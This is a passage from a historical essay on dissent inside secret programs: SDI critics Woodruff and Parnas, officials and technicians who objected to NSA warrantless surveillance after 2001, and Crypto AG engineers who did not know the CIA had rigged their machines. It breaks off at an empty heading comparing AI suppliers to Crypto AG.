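Very little of this helped an outside physicist decide who was right. In the public version of its 1988 report, GAO replaced secret details with general phrases in brackets. Teller's date for reaching Excalibur's brightness and the date Woodruff gave assuming extra funding both became "in the foreseeable future", so a reader can't tell how far apart the two dates were.

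GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), an earlier audit, had run into the same difficulty. It supported the Department of Energy's denial of a newspaper report that the instruments measuring the laser had a "design flaw", but the auditors wrote that they could not explain the basis for their conclusion "in this unclassified document". They disclosed that scientists had found problems with the accuracy of some data and had reconfigured equipment. Scientists with security clearances were reviewing the work, and the department said that Livermore had requested most of the reviews. According to GAO, though, the critics named in the press were participants or peer reviewers, not independent outsiders.

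Woodruff kept to the secrecy rules even after his grievance became public. He told a reporter that "you will never know" which claims were wrong, because the information was "legitimately classified". Teller seems to have been less careful. In the Los Angeles Times article *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, Robert Scheer, a journalist and critic of SDI, writes that Teller told him about an X-ray laser test in April 1985, two weeks after it took place, and implied that it had succeeded. They were at San Jose airport, and Teller spoke in front of a tape recorder. Scheer adds that the results turned out to be false.

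Physics Today reported in June 1987 that a panel of nonpartisan scientists had reviewed secret research on directed-energy weapons, the class that includes lasers. One participant in the discussion, Marquet, called this "probably unique in government annals". Such an outside review needs the government's consent, so a dissenting employee cannot authorize one.

### Parnas argues in public

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, joined an SDI advisory panel on computing in May 1985. The panel paid $1,000 a day, as he recalls in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on June 28 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* describes him as the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit.

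Parnas had a security clearance, but his argument did not depend on classified information. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) explains that engineers can trust a bridge or an amplifier because a small change in its conditions produces a small change in its behavior, so a few tests reveal a good deal about the cases in between. Software has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in input can make it behave entirely differently. Nobody can test every state, and mathematical proof was then too cumbersome for large programs. Programmers made military software reliable by trying it under realistic conditions and repairing it, sometimes flying out to ships to do so.

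That remedy wasn't available for missile defense. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before programmers could fix the software. The attacker could also change the decoys on the day of the attack or destroy some of the computers. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good reason to rely on it beforehand.

Parnas's premises, including the president's publicly stated goal, were open to anyone, so others could dispute them on equal terms. Some fellow panel members replied that he had judged an undeveloped concept too soon. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel the program had appointed, concluded that suitable battle-management software was within reach. A critic could also say that Parnas had set too high a standard, since a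 defense meant to stop only some missiles could tolerate more failures. Parnas put his case to a congressional committee in December 1985, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985).

Parnas could speak to Congress and the press because his objection rested on general principles. Woodruff's objection depended on secret measurements and dates, so only people with clearances could assess it, and Batzel controlled his written access to them. But general reasoning could not have settled Woodruff's dispute over how bright the laser was and when it might improve. Some of Woodruff's case did not need to be secret. Batzel's admission that no data supported the desk-sized module revealed no design details, and GAO later printed it.

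Parnas also had less to lose than Woodruff. He gave up a consulting fee but kept his university post, while Woodruff's career was at the laboratory. Neither man can be shown to have changed the program's course.

### The campus pledge

The physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge at Cornell University in June 1985, according to Physics Today. Signers, who needed no access to secrets to make the pledge or argue for it, promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, they called the program "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that taking its money would lend it their universities' prestige.

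*Physics Today* reported that by May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments by the organizers' definition. That October, the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 leading physics departments had signed. The *Monitor* article is excerpted alongside the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

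Universities kept receiving SDI money despite the pledge. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* reports that SDI funding for academic institutions rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 dollars. The pledge might have contributed to the later fall, but these totals don't separate its effect from that of budget decisions. They also don't show how much more the program would have spent on campuses without the pledge. Many signers may never have wanted SDI money, and researchers in other fields could take it.

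The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists could have refused the money silently, but that the signers also wanted to reach Congress and the public. Scientists with industrial and government experience made a similar appeal in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986).

Open dissent was much rarer inside the weapons laboratories. José Fulco, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in the American Physical Society newsletter that he knew of only a handful of strong dissenters among more than two thousand technical and scientific staff. But he could count only those whose objections had reached him, and Woodruff had been objecting for almost four years before his grievance became public.

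## Officials and technicians who objected to warrantless surveillance after 2001

In March 2004 the White House asked the Justice Department to certify the legality of a secret surveillance program run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The officials in charge refused. Roy Woodruff had needed his director's approval to send a letter about the X-ray laser, but here the White House sought the objectors' approval. Other people who objected to the program, or to what grew out of it, had no certification to withhold, so they took their objections to an inspector general, congressional staff, the courts and the press.

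### Who knew about the program

President George W. Bush authorized the NSA's warrantless surveillance program on October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the NSA to get an order from a special court, which sits in secret, before collecting communications from wires inside the United States. Bush's authorization let the NSA collect the content of telephone calls and Internet messages without such an order when it had grounds to link one of the parties to terrorism. It also let the NSA gather metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. Analysts used metadata for "contact chaining." They started from a suspect's number, listed the numbers in contact with it, and then usually listed the numbers in contact with those.

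Justice Department lawyers had already rejected a milder form of this surveillance. In December 1999, the NSA proposed tracing contacts through American phone numbers while hiding those numbers from its own analysts. The lawyers replied that this was electronic surveillance under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and was not permissible, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009).

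By January 2007 the government had cleared 3,033 people for the secret program, including 1,936 at the NSA and 64 at the Justice Department outside the FBI. If each had independently had a one-in-200 chance of objecting, someone almost certainly would have. But most had no way to judge whether the program was legal. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the first 80 to 90 staff that the president had approved it and that the agency's general counsel had found it legal. Most operational staff could not read the authorization, and neither could the manager who approved the interception of content. The NSA's inspector general found that this secrecy was a primary cause of two early violations, in which staff broke terms they had never seen.

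At the CIA, analysts wrote the threat assessments that supported each renewal. At first they did not know what the assessments were for. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, describes how the CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph to their work, recommending the surveillance. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.)

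The White House restricted lawyers' access to the surveillance program most tightly. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions supporting the program and was the only person in that office who knew about it until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's role from the news. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the program the day he heard of it, and unsuccessfully asked the White House to give his deputy and chief of staff access. The only other Justice Department official outside the FBI with access was James Baker, who handled applications to the surveillance court and had come across signs of the program by accident. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later explained that extra lawyers were less valuable than extra operators because all lawyers would "have opinions".

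The NSA's general counsel learned of the program on its first day and judged it legal the next. When he asked to see Yoo's opinion, David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused and read him a few paragraphs over the telephone. The agency's inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. The general counsel said the president would not allow the inspector general to be told sooner, and Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to tell him before operations had settled down. The inspector general then checked whether staff were following the authorization and found no intentional misuse. But Addington also refused to show him the legal opinion, so he could examine how the NSA carried out its orders but not the legal justification for them.

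### The refusal of March 2004

Patrick Philbin took over John Yoo's role at the Justice Department in 2003 and soon found a serious omission in Yoo's legal opinions. Yoo had argued that Congress had not clearly restricted the president's wartime surveillance, but he did not mention a section of the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. That section suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. The opinions also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so nobody at the department had properly reviewed what the agency was doing.

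In November 2003, Philbin persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, access to the program. Goldsmith and Philbin at first advised Ashcroft to keep signing while they worked on a better analysis, but in December they told the White House that the program might not survive in its existing form. Goldsmith thought he would need a more senior ally, so he pressed for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, to be given access too. The White House agreed in late January 2004.

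Each authorization lasted about 45 days, and the one then in force expired on March 11, 2004. Ashcroft told Comey on March 4 that he shared the lawyers' concerns. He fell seriously ill the same day, and Comey took over his powers. On March 6 Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities had to stop. On March 9 Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he was putting "thousands" of lives at risk. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that information from the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though it had value in some cases.

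On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the new authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey heard they were coming and got there first with Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft, who had recently had surgery, repeated the legal objections from his bed and then said his view did not matter, because Comey was the attorney general.

Bush signed the authorization the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in Ashcroft's place. Addington asked Hayden, "Will you do it?" Hayden decided to continue, citing the NSA's own lawyers, the program's value, and support from congressional leaders at a White House briefing the day before. Nobody from the Justice Department had been at the briefing to explain the objection, and three of the congressional leaders, including Nancy Pelosi, later denied that the meeting had reached any such consensus.

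Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, FBI director Robert Mueller wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the bureau from the program. He added that he would have to resign if the president ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey believed that a large part of his staff would leave with him.

Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. Goldsmith had advised him that the president's interpretation of the law bound the whole executive branch, including the acting attorney general. That left resignation as the main way to refuse. Comey and Mueller saw Bush later that morning. Comey came away thinking that nobody had fully told the president about the legal problem, although Bush's staff had known of it for weeks. Unlike Szilard, whose 1945 petition ended in a locked file, these objectors could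 put their case to the president in person. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution, and the White House gave more lawyers access to the program that day. On March 17 Bush agreed to change the program.

| Type of collection | In March 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | Stopped on March 26 | Resumed under a court order of July 14, 2004 |
| Telephone metadata in bulk | Continued | Moved to a court order on May 24, 2006 |
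| Content of calls and Internet messages | Continued | Moved to court orders in January 2007, then to new laws in 2007 and 2008 |

The NSA also had to block access to the Internet metadata it had already gathered. In the same month, it stopped using the program against Iraq's intelligence service, a use Bush had approved around the time of the 2003 invasion. The interruption to Internet metadata lasted 110 days. The NSA's inspector general concluded that the July order gave the agency essentially the same authority as before, except that it specified which data links the NSA could tap and limited how many people could see the results.

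### Why the signature mattered

The five inspectors general point out that no law required the attorney general to certify the program. Gonzales told them that the signature reassured the NSA and the telephone and Internet companies, and would help politically if Congress or an inspector general investigated.

Some companies sought legal assurances from the government. One Internet provider asked for a letter from the attorney general in 2002 and, according to the NSA's general counsel, stayed out because of concerns about liability. In 2003 a company already in the program asked for a written opinion and an order to comply, and Attorney General Ashcroft sent it a letter that August. After the hospital visit, the NSA had to tell the participating companies that the president's counsel had approved the latest authorization. There is no record that any of them withdrew over the change in who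 approved it.

A substitute signature kept the program running for at least a few days. Mueller was harder to work around, because the FBI investigated the program's leads inside the United States. On March 16 Gonzales called Mueller to ask whether he would resign if the president went ahead. Gonzales later said that the threatened resignations were not the reason for Bush's decision, but declined to elaborate. In a classified report, partly released after *The New York Times* sued for it, the Justice Department's inspector general wrote that the threats appeared to be a significant factor. Gonzales's call to Mueller makes the inspector general's explanation more likely.

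The expiry date also helped. Goldsmith and Philbin had been raising doubts for months, but the White House could put off answering them until it needed the next certification. The order to stop collecting Internet metadata then came thirteen days after their demand on March 6.

An official's approval can also protect a program from objections. Ashcroft had approved every renewal for more than two years, but he wrote in May 2004 that he had misunderstood what the NSA was doing. His approval reassured Hayden that the program was lawful. After the White House made the changes, the objectors provided the legal defense for what was left. Goldsmith and Philbin argued in a 108-page opinion, completed on May 6, that Congress had permitted the surveillance when it authorized force against al-Qaeda. They had disputed the legal authority for the program but had never opposed the program itself. Newspapers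 reported the hospital visit in January 2006, but the public had no detailed account of it until Comey testified to the Senate in May 2007.

### Binney, Drake and the Pentagon's inspector general

William Binney, a mathematician, had worked at the NSA for more than 30 years and helped build ThinThread, an experimental system for sifting communications. It encrypted Americans' identities so that analysts could not see them without legal approval. The agency preferred Trailblazer, a far more expensive system that contractors were to build. Binney retired in October 2001 with two colleagues, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis. He has said that people still at the NSA told him the agency was using parts of ThinThread on Americans' records without its privacy protections.

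In September 2002 the three men and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee's staff, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste and mismanagement. They argued that the NSA had rejected a cheap, working system and chosen an expensive one that didn't work. They did not ask the inspector general to decide whether the surveillance was legal. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the agency, became an important witness.

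Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, asked an agency lawyer whether the warrantless surveillance program was legal, and the lawyer told him it was. He also spoke to congressional investigators. Diane Roark, a staff member on the House Intelligence Committee, went to the committee's leaders and then to Michael Hayden, the NSA director. The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, had known about the program since a White House briefing in October 2001, so Roark was trying to warn someone who knew more than she did and could not discuss it with her.

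The inspector general finished the audit in December 2004 and largely supported the complaint, finding that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully do the job. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most accounts. The audit stayed secret until a heavily redacted version came out in 2011. The complaint was much easier to handle than the objection behind it, because an inspector general could compare the cost and performance of two computer systems without deciding whether the president could override the 1978 act.

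After *The New York Times* exposed part of the program in December 2005, the FBI looked for the newspaper's sources among people known to have complained. In July 2007 armed agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, but prosecutors charged none of them. Agents searched Drake's house that November. He had been in touch with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter who wrote about Trailblazer, though he said he had given her nothing classified. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping secret documents at home, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. His lawyers said he had gathered some of the papers for the inspector general.

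In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service and criticized the government for the long delay. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there passed Drake's name to the Justice Department. If Crane is right, Drake's use of the approved channel helped identify him as a suspect.

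### Thomas Tamm and the press

Thomas Tamm was a lawyer in the Justice Department office that applied to the surveillance court. Baker was the only person there with access to the program until March 2004. The court's presiding judge told the department to bring certain applications only to her, to keep the program's results from reaching the other judges. Baker had to ask his staff to change their paperwork without telling them why. He told them they did not have to sign anything they were uncomfortable with, and he sometimes had to give cases to other lawyers.

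So Baker's staff could refuse even though they knew nothing about the program, and their refusals had almost no effect because a colleague could sign instead. But they could tell from the strange procedure that something was being hidden. Tamm noticed that some cases followed a special route, and colleagues told him that the program behind it was probably illegal. He approached a former colleague who worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the colleague would not discuss it. In the spring of 2004 he called *The New York Times* from a pay phone in a subway station.

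Tamm could tell the reporters that the program existed but not how it worked. The newspaper had about a dozen sources in all. Officials argued that publication would harm national security, and the newspaper held the story for about a year. It published on December 16, 2005, and the next day Bush confirmed that the government was intercepting international calls and messages.

The article's results were larger than those of March 2004, but slower. In January 2006 the NSA briefed all the members of the surveillance court, where previously only the presiding judge had known. One telephone company no longer wanted to hand over records on the president's word alone, so the government obtained a court order for them that May. Orders for content followed in January 2007. They required so much paperwork that the number of foreign telephone numbers and email addresses the NSA was monitoring fell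 from 11,000 to 3,000. The last presidential authorization expired on February 1. The article was not the only cause of these changes, since Justice Department lawyers had begun exploring a court order for content before the article appeared.

Congress then reversed much of this. Its 2008 amendments to the surveillance act allowed the government to intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States without an individual order for each target. The five inspectors general say this gave the government broader authority over international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged. The courts did little to restrain the program either. A federal judge in Detroit ruled it unconstitutional in August 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case a year later because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

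FBI agents searched Tamm's home in August 2007, and he identified himself publicly in *Newsweek* the following year. The Justice Department dropped its investigation in 2011 without charging him. In 2016 he accepted a public censure from the District of Columbia's highest court for revealing the confidences of his client, the Justice Department.

### Mark Klein and the locked room

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician in San Francisco who never worked for the government and had no security clearance. In 2003 he looked after equipment that carried Internet traffic. He found that the company had installed splitters, which divide the light in a fiber-optic cable so that an identical copy travels down a second cable. The copies went to Room 641A, a locked room one floor below that only an NSA-approved technician could enter. Klein also obtained wiring diagrams and a list of the room's equipment,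 which included machines designed to analyze large volumes of traffic.

Klein retired in 2004. After the *Times* story he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that was about to sue AT&T. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on grounds of state secrecy, but Congress ended it by granting the telephone companies legal immunity in the 2008 amendments. In a second suit, against the government, a judge ruled in 2015 that Klein, who had never seen inside the room, could not establish its content, function or purpose from his own knowledge. That suit ended in 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

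Klein's main inference was sound. The NSA Office of the Inspector General confirms that companies, which it identifies only by letters, gave the agency access to communications links, and that the agency sent target lists to equipment on company premises. But Klein saw the copying, not the selection that followed. Between 2001 and 2007 the NSA chose about 37,700 telephone numbers and email addresses for interception under the program, about 8% of them belonging to targets in the United States. From outside the room, Klein could not tell whether the agency kept everything that passed through the splitter or only the messages of those targets.

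Neither AT&T nor the government punished him. He had already retired, and he had signed no agreement to protect government secrets.

### Edward Snowden's disclosures

The 2008 amendments also required the inspectors general to review Bush's program. Edward Snowden, a computer specialist who worked for NSA contractors, came across the classified draft by the agency's inspector general. He told *The New York Times* in 2013 that it helped persuade him to act because it showed senior officials breaking the law without consequences. *The Guardian* published the draft on June 27, 2013, three weeks after its first story from his documents.

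The first story reproduced a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. This was part of the bulk telephone collection that had continued in 2004 and moved to court orders in 2006. Earlier lawsuits had failed for lack of such evidence. Four months before the story, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to the 2008 amendments because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now use the order to prove that the government had its records. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the bulk program. The USA Freedom Act, passed the following month, ended the collection. Telephone companies now kept the records, and the government needed a court order to search them. The interception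 of foreigners' messages under the 2008 amendments continued, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024.

Snowden has said he raised concerns with more than ten officials before he went to the press. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. Records that *Vice News* obtained in 2016 show some further contact with agency staff but no clear complaint about mass surveillance. His account of formal objections is therefore unproven on the public record. As a contractor, he had weaker legal protection against retaliation than a government employee, and he has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for distrusting official channels.

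Even a perfect complaint that the whole telephone program lacked legal authority would probably have failed, because it would have gone to people who had already accepted the program. The surveillance court had been renewing it about every 90 days, and the intelligence committees knew about it. The court did enforce its own rules. In 2009, after learning that the NSA was checking thousands of numbers that did not meet the required standard, it temporarily barred the agency from searching the records without case-by-case approval, except in emergencies. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the program and opposed it, but could not describe it in public. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir."

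Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He had already left for Hong Kong, and he then went to Russia, which made him a citizen in 2022. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had done tremendous damage, and that most of the roughly 1.5 million documents it said he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden disputes that figure and says he gave journalists a selection of documents and took no copies to Russia.

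The government's detailed damage assessments remain largely secret, so outsiders cannot settle how much harm Snowden's disclosures did. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified records, reported in 2014 that it knew of no terrorist threat to the United States in which the telephone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Exposing that program therefore probably did little harm. The case against Snowden is stronger for the documents about spying on foreign governments and militaries. They revealed methods that other countries could then avoid, and he did not need them to complain about the collection of Americans' telephone records.

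## Crypto AG: employees who did not know their product was rigged

For almost half a century the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments in more than 120 countries. Many of the machines were deliberately weakened so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. Most of the engineers who developed the machines and the salesmen who sold them did not know this, though several engineers noticed the weaknesses and some quietly fixed them.

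The full story came out in February 2020, through a joint investigation by the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) relied on an internal CIA history finished in 2004 and on recollections that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Neither government disputed that the documents were genuine. The officials who wrote them regarded the operation as a triumph and had little reason to dwell on the staff their agencies had deceived. *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020) is a useful check on these accounts because the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, which produced it, had access to Swiss police and intelligence files.

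### How the CIA came to own the company

Boris Hagelin, the founder, made his fortune by designing a portable encryption machine for the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved, and to sell older, weaker ones to other governments.

Electronics let the agencies go further. This kind of encryption machine combines a message with a long stream of characters that looks random, and the receiver's machine uses the same secret key to reproduce the stream. An NSA analyst realized that a circuit could produce a stream that seemed random and endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto AG released its first all-electronic machine, whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

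Hagelin was nearing 80 when the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in equal shares in June 1970. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by researchers who took part in the investigation, puts it at about $7 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies. The company kept making secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines.

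### How the designs reached the engineers

Crypto AG had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s. The chief executives knew who owned it, but only one member of the new board did. Heinz Wagner, who became chief executive in 1976, came from the German company Siemens and had trained at the NSA the previous autumn.

The agencies needed to get their designs to Crypto AG's engineers without revealing where the designs came from. The German cipher service passed its designs through Siemens, which officially advised Crypto AG on technical matters in return for 5% of sales. The Americans used Intercom Associates, a front company staffed by the CIA and NSA, which either advised Crypto AG directly or worked through the American electronics company Motorola. To a Crypto AG engineer, a rigged algorithm (the mathematical procedure that scrambles the message) looked like advice from an outside consultant.

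NSA representatives who visited the factory in August 1970 saw that this would be hard to keep up. The engineers were doing their jobs well, making improvements for almost any customer who asked, and each improvement might make another country's messages unreadable to the NSA.

### The engineers who repaired the machines

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, was the first serious problem. In 1974 he strengthened a machine after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness in it. He then repaired a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, apparently without permission. The original design had hidden the secret key in the signal that began each transmission, where anyone who knew about it could pick it up. In March 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, Wagner fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious with Wagner because it thought Frutiger had worked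 out the company's secret and would be less of a risk if he stayed on the payroll.

In 2020 Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had chosen to leave for reasons of conscience. Minutes of a 1975 meeting show that he attended it with CIA and NSA officers from Intercom Associates, so he may well have known more than the other engineers. The CIA's history contradicts his account of how he left, but the repairs are undisputed.

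Two of the engineers who stayed found more problems. In 1978 Jürg Spörndli redesigned the algorithm of a machine that Egypt had complained about and made it unbreakable, but the company delivered the NSA's weaker version. In February 1979 he showed that he could break the company's newest series by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Mengia Caflisch joined the research department in 1978, although the NSA had warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting." She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not break the encryption. Managers noticed only after fifty machines containing her algorithm had left the production line. They sold those machines to banks, which were not intelligence targets, and put the rigged algorithm in the rest.

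These engineers had a clear professional standard, that an encryption machine should protect its user's secrets. They could test whether a design met it, but no manager wanted to hear the results. "Not all questions appeared to be welcome," Caflisch told Miller.

Their criticism even helped the operation by exposing a weakness in the rigged design before a customer found it. After Spörndli broke the new series, the NSA wrote a replacement algorithm that resisted his method, though the agency could still break it with more effort. When Argentina's navy discovered the same weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, he could offer the replacement at once.

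### How managers answered them

Wagner eventually told a small group of researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." They took this to mean the German government restricted the company's technology, and they seem to have stopped pressing him. The remark was true, and it worked better than a denial because it explained what they had seen. An engineer could accept government limits on a sensitive product without suspecting that intelligence agencies owned the company.

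The agencies also wanted someone inside the company with enough standing to silence technical objections. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, in a Munich hotel. As scientific adviser, he met the American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought back designs for the engineers to build. The CIA's history says he had a technical prominence "that no one in [Crypto AG] could challenge." He and the agencies agreed that a rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and that its flaw had to look like a mistake if anyone found it.

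According to Crypto Museum, Widman sometimes refused to produce a breakable machine for a particular customer, and the agencies tolerated it. If so, he had more power to refuse than any of the engineers he misled, because he knew what each design was for and the CIA considered him irreplaceable. But the agencies had chosen him partly for his sympathy with the United States, and he later described the work as his mission in life.

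### Hans Bühler's arrest

The salesmen ran a risk they did not know about. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a Berlin disco. Iran used Crypto AG machines and knew that Libya did too. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, at length that year, and arrested him on a sales trip to Tehran in March 1992. Miller writes that Iran was finally acting on its suspicions about the machines. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* instead reports the CIA's later view that Iran probably wanted a hostage to trade for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested, and adds that the Iranian charges did not mention rigged equipment.

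Bühler spent nine months in prison, where the Iranians interrogated him three times a day. He could not have told them the secret, because he did not know it. The company got him out in January 1993 by paying $1 million that the BND had secretly supplied. The BND had hoped to split the cost with the CIA, but the White House refused.

Bühler came home convinced that his interrogators knew something about his employer that he did not. He began talking to the press, and the company fired him that March, against the wishes of its owners. He then contacted Frutiger and other former colleagues. In December he accepted 250,000 Swiss francs to settle his financial claims. The agreement did not stop him from speaking.

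On March 23, 1994, Bühler appeared on Swiss and Austrian television in a program that accused German and American intelligence of manipulating the machines. Frutiger appeared in silhouette with his voice distorted. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner and knew the accusations were true, denied everything on the same program and blamed disgruntled employees. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation. A book about the case published at the same time contained some unsupported claims, including one about the suspicious death of Hagelin's son, which made the rest easier to dismiss.

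The company obtained a court order in July 1994 barring Bühler from repeating his accusations, and then sued him. The CIA planned to draw out the case until he ran out of money or patience. In July 1995 the court ruled that Bühler had to prove his claims, but also that Crypto AG had to prove it had never rigged its machines, which was a serious danger for the owners. A few weeks later Bühler breached the order by giving an interview to the *Baltimore Sun*, which let the company force a settlement. He declared that his accusations had no basis and agreed to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press again. He died in July 2018, a year and a half before journalists proved him largely right.

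### What the Swiss police could establish

Both men also went to the authorities. After losing his job in 1977, Frutiger used army contacts to reach the Swiss federal police. The GPDel does not name him but reports that the former head of development told the police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. His account was essentially correct, and the public did not learn these facts until 43 years later.

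Army signals experts advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the experts reported that they could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the machine's circuits did not match the user manual. Crypto Museum concludes that the test showed Frutiger's charges to be valid. But the mismatch could also have been a design error, and the agencies meant their flaws to look like design errors.

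The police tried again in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and directors, and only two could describe manipulation from their own knowledge. One engineer, who had worked there for 27 years, claimed to have proof but said his nondisclosure agreement stopped him from producing it. Frutiger, by now frightened, changed his story and denied being the man in silhouette. The police closed the inquiry in May 1995 without finding out who owned the company.

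Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, and it had begun collecting technical details so that it could read the weak machines' messages itself. When the police asked, it told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. The GPDel found no political interference in the police work, but concluded that the intelligence service had no right to put its own interests ahead of a criminal inquiry.

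### Why suspicion did not end the operation

Doubts inside the company lasted more than twenty years and had some effect. The repairs made Syrian traffic unreadable for a time, and Crypto AG's engineers gave Yugoslavia a fix before the NSA could supply its own. After Bühler's broadcast, at least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts. Fear of exposure had also helped persuade the BND to agree in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

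The engineers could prove that an algorithm was weak but not that anyone had weakened it on purpose. To prove intent, they needed to know who owned the company, and the owners had hidden their identity far more carefully than the flaws. Most of the staff also had only part of the evidence. One had seen a replaced algorithm, another a visiting consultant, another an angry customer, and no one inside the company could safely put these together. After Bühler lost his job, he did so by telephoning former colleagues, and the company had to go to court to stop him.

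Even customers with their own codebreakers were slow to act. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, its officials were certain that Britain had read their messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said the main machines were unbreakable. Argentina kept buying. Iran resumed its purchases soon after releasing Bühler. Since these governments stayed with the company after losing a war or arresting its salesman, an engineer's warning would probably not have driven many customers away.

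Some employees also found reasons to stay, since the pay was good and the official purpose of the work was respectable. Spörndli said he sometimes told himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were doing. He now calls this a cheap excuse. The argument had some basis, since the machines gave American officials insight into Iran's thinking during the 1979 hostage crisis. But he could not weigh it properly without knowing which countries' messages the agencies were reading or what they did with the results. Caflisch left in 1995, partly because of her doubts, and wondered in 2020 whether she should have left earlier.

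The exposure hurt people who had even less to do with the operation. A Swedish entrepreneur had bought the company's brand and international business in 2018 and said he had not known of the CIA's involvement. The Swiss government suspended his firm's general export license, and in July 2020 a newspaper reported that the firm was about to dismiss 83 of its 85 employees. The GPDel recommended that politicians weigh the consequences for the company's staff before any future operation of this kind.

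### How far AI suppliers resemble Crypto AG

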